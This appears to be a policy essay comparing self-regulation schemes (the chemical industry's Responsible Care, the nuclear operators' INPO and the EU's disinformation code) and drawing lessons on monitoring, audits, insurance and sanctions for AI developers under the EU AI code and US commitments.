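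The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, but this is weak evidence that Responsible Care worked. When King and Lenox compared the years before and after the programme began, they found that non-members' annual rate of reduction had risen by about 11 percentage points and members' by less than 2. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut their sulphur oxide emissions intensity by 39% since 2017. Without the same figure for non-members, readers can't tell how much of that decline is due to the programme.

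### Do members pollute more?

Companies choose whether to join, which makes it harder to compare members with non-members. If the companies that find it hardest to cut pollution join to get help, the programme will look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with instrumental variables, factors that affect whether a company joins but should not directly affect pollution at a given plant.

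One set of instrumental variables came from the company's other plants. If local regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper or more attractive for the whole company, but pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana does not fall as a direct result. Differences in pollution that follow from this outside pressure to join are therefore better evidence of the effect of membership.

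By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel more than three years of progress. The exact figure is uncertain because the method fails if a company that learns a cleaner process in New Jersey also installs it in Louisiana. In an earlier version of the paper that covered fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average effect on pollution intensity in most of their models and an increase of 7 to 9% in several. The finding that membership did not reduce pollution is more reliable than the size of the increase.

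King and Lenox offer a plausible explanation for why a safety programme might do harm. Membership makes companies look alike from outside, so after an accident or a lawsuit, a poor performer can point to it as proof that it took care. Once public pressure eases, the company has less reason to spend money on cutting emissions.

The programme does seem to have reduced accidents, though. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year. Companies may have put more effort into preventing accidents than into cutting emissions because an explosion makes the news and damages the whole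 industry, while few people notice slightly higher emissions.

### After outside certification

The association responded to the criticism by changing the programme's leadership, introducing outside verification and designing a system for disciplining members that did not comply, according to King's Tuck School of Business essay, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* King thought the changes were having a positive effect.

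Two later studies compared how members and non-members changed after 2005, when certification by outside auditors became mandatory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents.

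| Study | Plants | Years | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 | 1987–1996 | Emissions relative to similar plants | Members improved more slowly or no differently |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 | 1988–2001 | Toxicity-weighted pollution | 15.9% higher for members |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 | 1988–2001 | Accidents | 69.3% fewer for members, or about 15% fewer with matching |
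| Li and colleagues | 1,136 | 1996–2010 | Accidents after mandatory certification | No significant effect |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 | 1996–2010 | Emissions after mandatory certification | No discernible effect |

The two certification studies cannot rule out a small benefit, but they weaken the case that audits alone can fix a voluntary scheme. A likely reason they found no clear benefit is that the codes set no emission levels, so an auditor could confirm that a company had the required procedures while its plant polluted as much as before.

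### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

US nuclear power is the usual example of self-regulation that works. In December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down, the utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the presidential commission's report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, gives the fullest account of how INPO works and considers whether oil companies should copy it.

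When the commission reported, INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were INPO's own inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were engineers from other utilities who came for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and a week or two writing the report. INPO matched industry salaries, so it did not have the recruitment problem that public regulators such as the EU's AI Office have.

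INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5, and the public never saw the grades. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

The grades also affected insurance premiums. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, could look at them in INPO's office, and it charged well-rated plants less. No utility ever tried to leave INPO. One that left would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have soon faced a discussion about cancelling its cover.

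Peer pressure did not always work. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not respond adequately. INPO had information and credibility among engineers, but it could not close the plant. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), then ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO criticised it so harshly that several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

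Emergency shutdowns and workers' collective exposure to radiation fell sharply in the following decades. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every operator joined at about the same time, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the same accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

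The arrangement is now under strain. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully, while Oklo hoped to join. The NRC, meanwhile, was planning fewer inspections. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and described INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". In September the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules (Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*).

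That reasoning is risky because INPO's influence came partly from the NRC's backing. The safety record is therefore weak evidence that the industry would behave equally well with less supervision. The new companies also have less reason to join INPO if the NRC is reducing its oversight.

### The EU's disinformation code

Online platforms are a closer comparison for AI developers because they too are few, large and mostly American. The EU also moved them from self-regulation to co-regulation in stages, so each new version of the code shows what the previous one lacked.

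Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation in October 2018, after the European Commission warned that it might otherwise propose legislation. Their commitments included cutting off advertising money to sites that spread disinformation, labelling political advertisements and acting against fake accounts. Before the launch, a board of media organisations, fact-checkers and academics that advised on the text objected that the code had no measurable objectives or means of enforcement.

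The Commission came to much the same conclusion two years later, in its assessment of September 2020. It credited the code with making platforms more open about their policies, but found that they lacked common definitions and applied the commitments inconsistently across services and countries. It also found that nobody could measure the results properly without shared indicators and better access to data.

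The revised code of June 2022 was far more detailed, with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. The largest platforms had to report every six months, with figures for each member state. The code had no penalty for leaving, and Twitter (now X) withdrew in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought it.

A pilot study under the code soon roughly compared X with the platforms that had stayed. TrustLab, a company that measures harmful content, searched six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain. It reported in September 2023 that disinformation was easiest to find on X and hardest on YouTube. The study measured the platforms only once, so it cannot show whether leaving the code made disinformation on X worse, or whether X left because it already cared less about the problem.

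On 1 July 2025 the text became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. It is still voluntary, but the largest platforms must now have independent auditors check each year whether they keep their commitments. Following the code can help a platform show it is addressing the risks the act requires it to reduce, and refusing to take part without explanation can count against it.

The companies cut their commitments before the change. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube. The research organisation Democracy Reporting International found that the largest platforms and search engines had signed up to nearly a third fewer measures than in 2022. California's SB 53 has the same problem, because a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

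X was still bound by the Digital Services Act after it withdrew from the code. The Commission could not have fined X under the code alone, but in December 2025 it fined the platform over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, all of which the Act regulates directly.

### Responsive regulation

The main theory behind these schemes comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They argue that a regulator should start with persuasion and become tougher only if a company fails to cooperate. They picture the options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties, and the loss of a licence at the top. Most cases should end near the base, but only because companies know that the regulator can go higher.

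The argument draws on game theory. A company and its regulator both save time and money if they cooperate, but the company gains more if it cheats while the regulator trusts it. Honest companies have no reason to be open with a regulator that always punishes, and companies are more likely to cheat if it never does. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend a version of tit for tat, in which the regulator cooperates first, punishes cheating and forgives a company that reforms.

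They also propose "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them and the law punishes breaches. Existing AI law adopts only parts of this. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but no official has to approve the framework first, either there or in the EU.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose countering regulatory capture by giving public-interest groups a formal role, with the same information as the regulator and the power to act if the regulator does not. The Signatory Taskforce for the EU's AI code brings the companies and the AI Office together without any such group.

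Later research on particular industries suggests that schemes succeed when outsiders monitor members, violations bring sanctions, the threat of law is credible, and members suffer from each other's failures. King and Lenox stress outside monitoring and sanctions. They argue that "informed outsiders" should administer the sanctions because a trade association is too close to its members and antitrust law limits how it can punish them.

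### Monitoring AI developers

Outside monitoring is harder for AI than for chemicals or nuclear power. King and Lenox could do their study only because a law already required thousands of plants to report their emissions in pounds. A reactor's emergency shutdowns are just as easy to count. AI has no comparable measure of danger, and two competent institutes can get different results from the same model.

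Counts of serious incidents might be a partial substitute, but there are too few AI developers for the counts to be very reliable. The accident study implies that without Responsible Care, about four in every 100 chemical plants would have had an accident each year. At that rate, 3,000 plants would have roughly 130 accidents a year, while 20 AI developers would have fewer than one. With so few accidents, even a programme that prevented two-thirds of them could take decades to show a clear effect. AI developers may have incidents much more often, as events in the summer of 2026 suggest, but the number recorded would also depend on how willing each company was to report them.

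A common register would still help. The EU's AI code already requires signatories to report serious incidents, and the AI Office could publish totals by type and severity in a fixed format. Common reporting has also helped INPO. According to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with an INPO executive, all the stations INPO covers began reporting the same data only about three years ago, which made it much easier to see which ones needed attention.

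AI companies would find peer inspection difficult to copy. An engineer from one utility can inspect another's reactor without learning much that would help win customers, because utilities compete little and use similar designs. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would see some of its most valuable secrets. Oil regulators raised the same objection to a body like INPO for offshore drilling. AI companies could start with less commercially sensitive subjects, such as whether test environments are properly cut off from the internet, and borrow inspectors from government institutes instead of competitors.

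### Sanctions and the threat of law

The EU comes closest to meeting these two conditions. The Commission's powers over AI providers form a pyramid much like Ayres and Braithwaite's, rising from requests for information to fines and the removal of a model from the market. But the NRC has a stronger position, because a nuclear plant needs a licence before it can operate, whereas an AI developer can release a model without prior approval.

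The White House accord of 2026 promises outside auditors but has no known penalty for companies that break it. Responsible Care gives reason to doubt that the auditors will be enough. Confirming that a company has a safety team and a board committee may not change its riskiest decisions. Audits would be more useful if they also covered results, such as whether an independent attacker could get past the safeguards, and if a bad report had consequences.

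Insurance could provide those consequences without a new regulator. It worked for nuclear plants because one industry-owned insurer covered the operators and trusted INPO's grades. AI developers have no equivalent body. Insurers also have little experience of large AI accidents to base premiums on, though they could start by requiring basic precautions as a condition of cover.

The threat of law also has to last. US developers currently have more to fear from California and New York than from the federal government. In the EU, the threat depends on enforcement. If the AI Office reduced its checks because signatories seemed to be behaving well, it would take the same risk the NRC is taking now.

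### Members who suffer from each other's failures

The nuclear industry's strongest motive was shared risk. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the first in-depth study of INPO, takes its title from the idea that an accident at one plant could threaten every operator. The shared risk gave well-run utilities a reason to pressure bad ones and lend them staff.

AI developers share some of this risk, since a catastrophe involving one company's model could lead to strict rules for all of them. Their small number also helps. A few large companies can watch each other more easily, and each is more likely to gain enough from the industry's good reputation to pay for protecting it. But they compete much harder than utilities. If one company has to withdraw a model, its customers can move to a competitor within days, so the competitor may profit from the failure. Some safety frameworks let a developer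 relax its own limits after a competitor releases something dangerous.

The two schemes also attracted different kinds of members. Responsible Care drew companies that polluted heavily for their sector, whereas most leading Western AI developers have signed the EU's code and many developers with weaker safety practices have not. Simply comparing signatories with non-signatories would therefore probably make the AI code look more effective than it is.

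Companies outside a scheme can also undo much of its benefit. INPO covers every US nuclear utility, but the EU's code does not cover Meta or the leading Chinese developers, some of which release models that anyone can download. An accident with one of those models would damage the signatories' reputation too, and they would have had no chance to inspect the developer or press it to improve.
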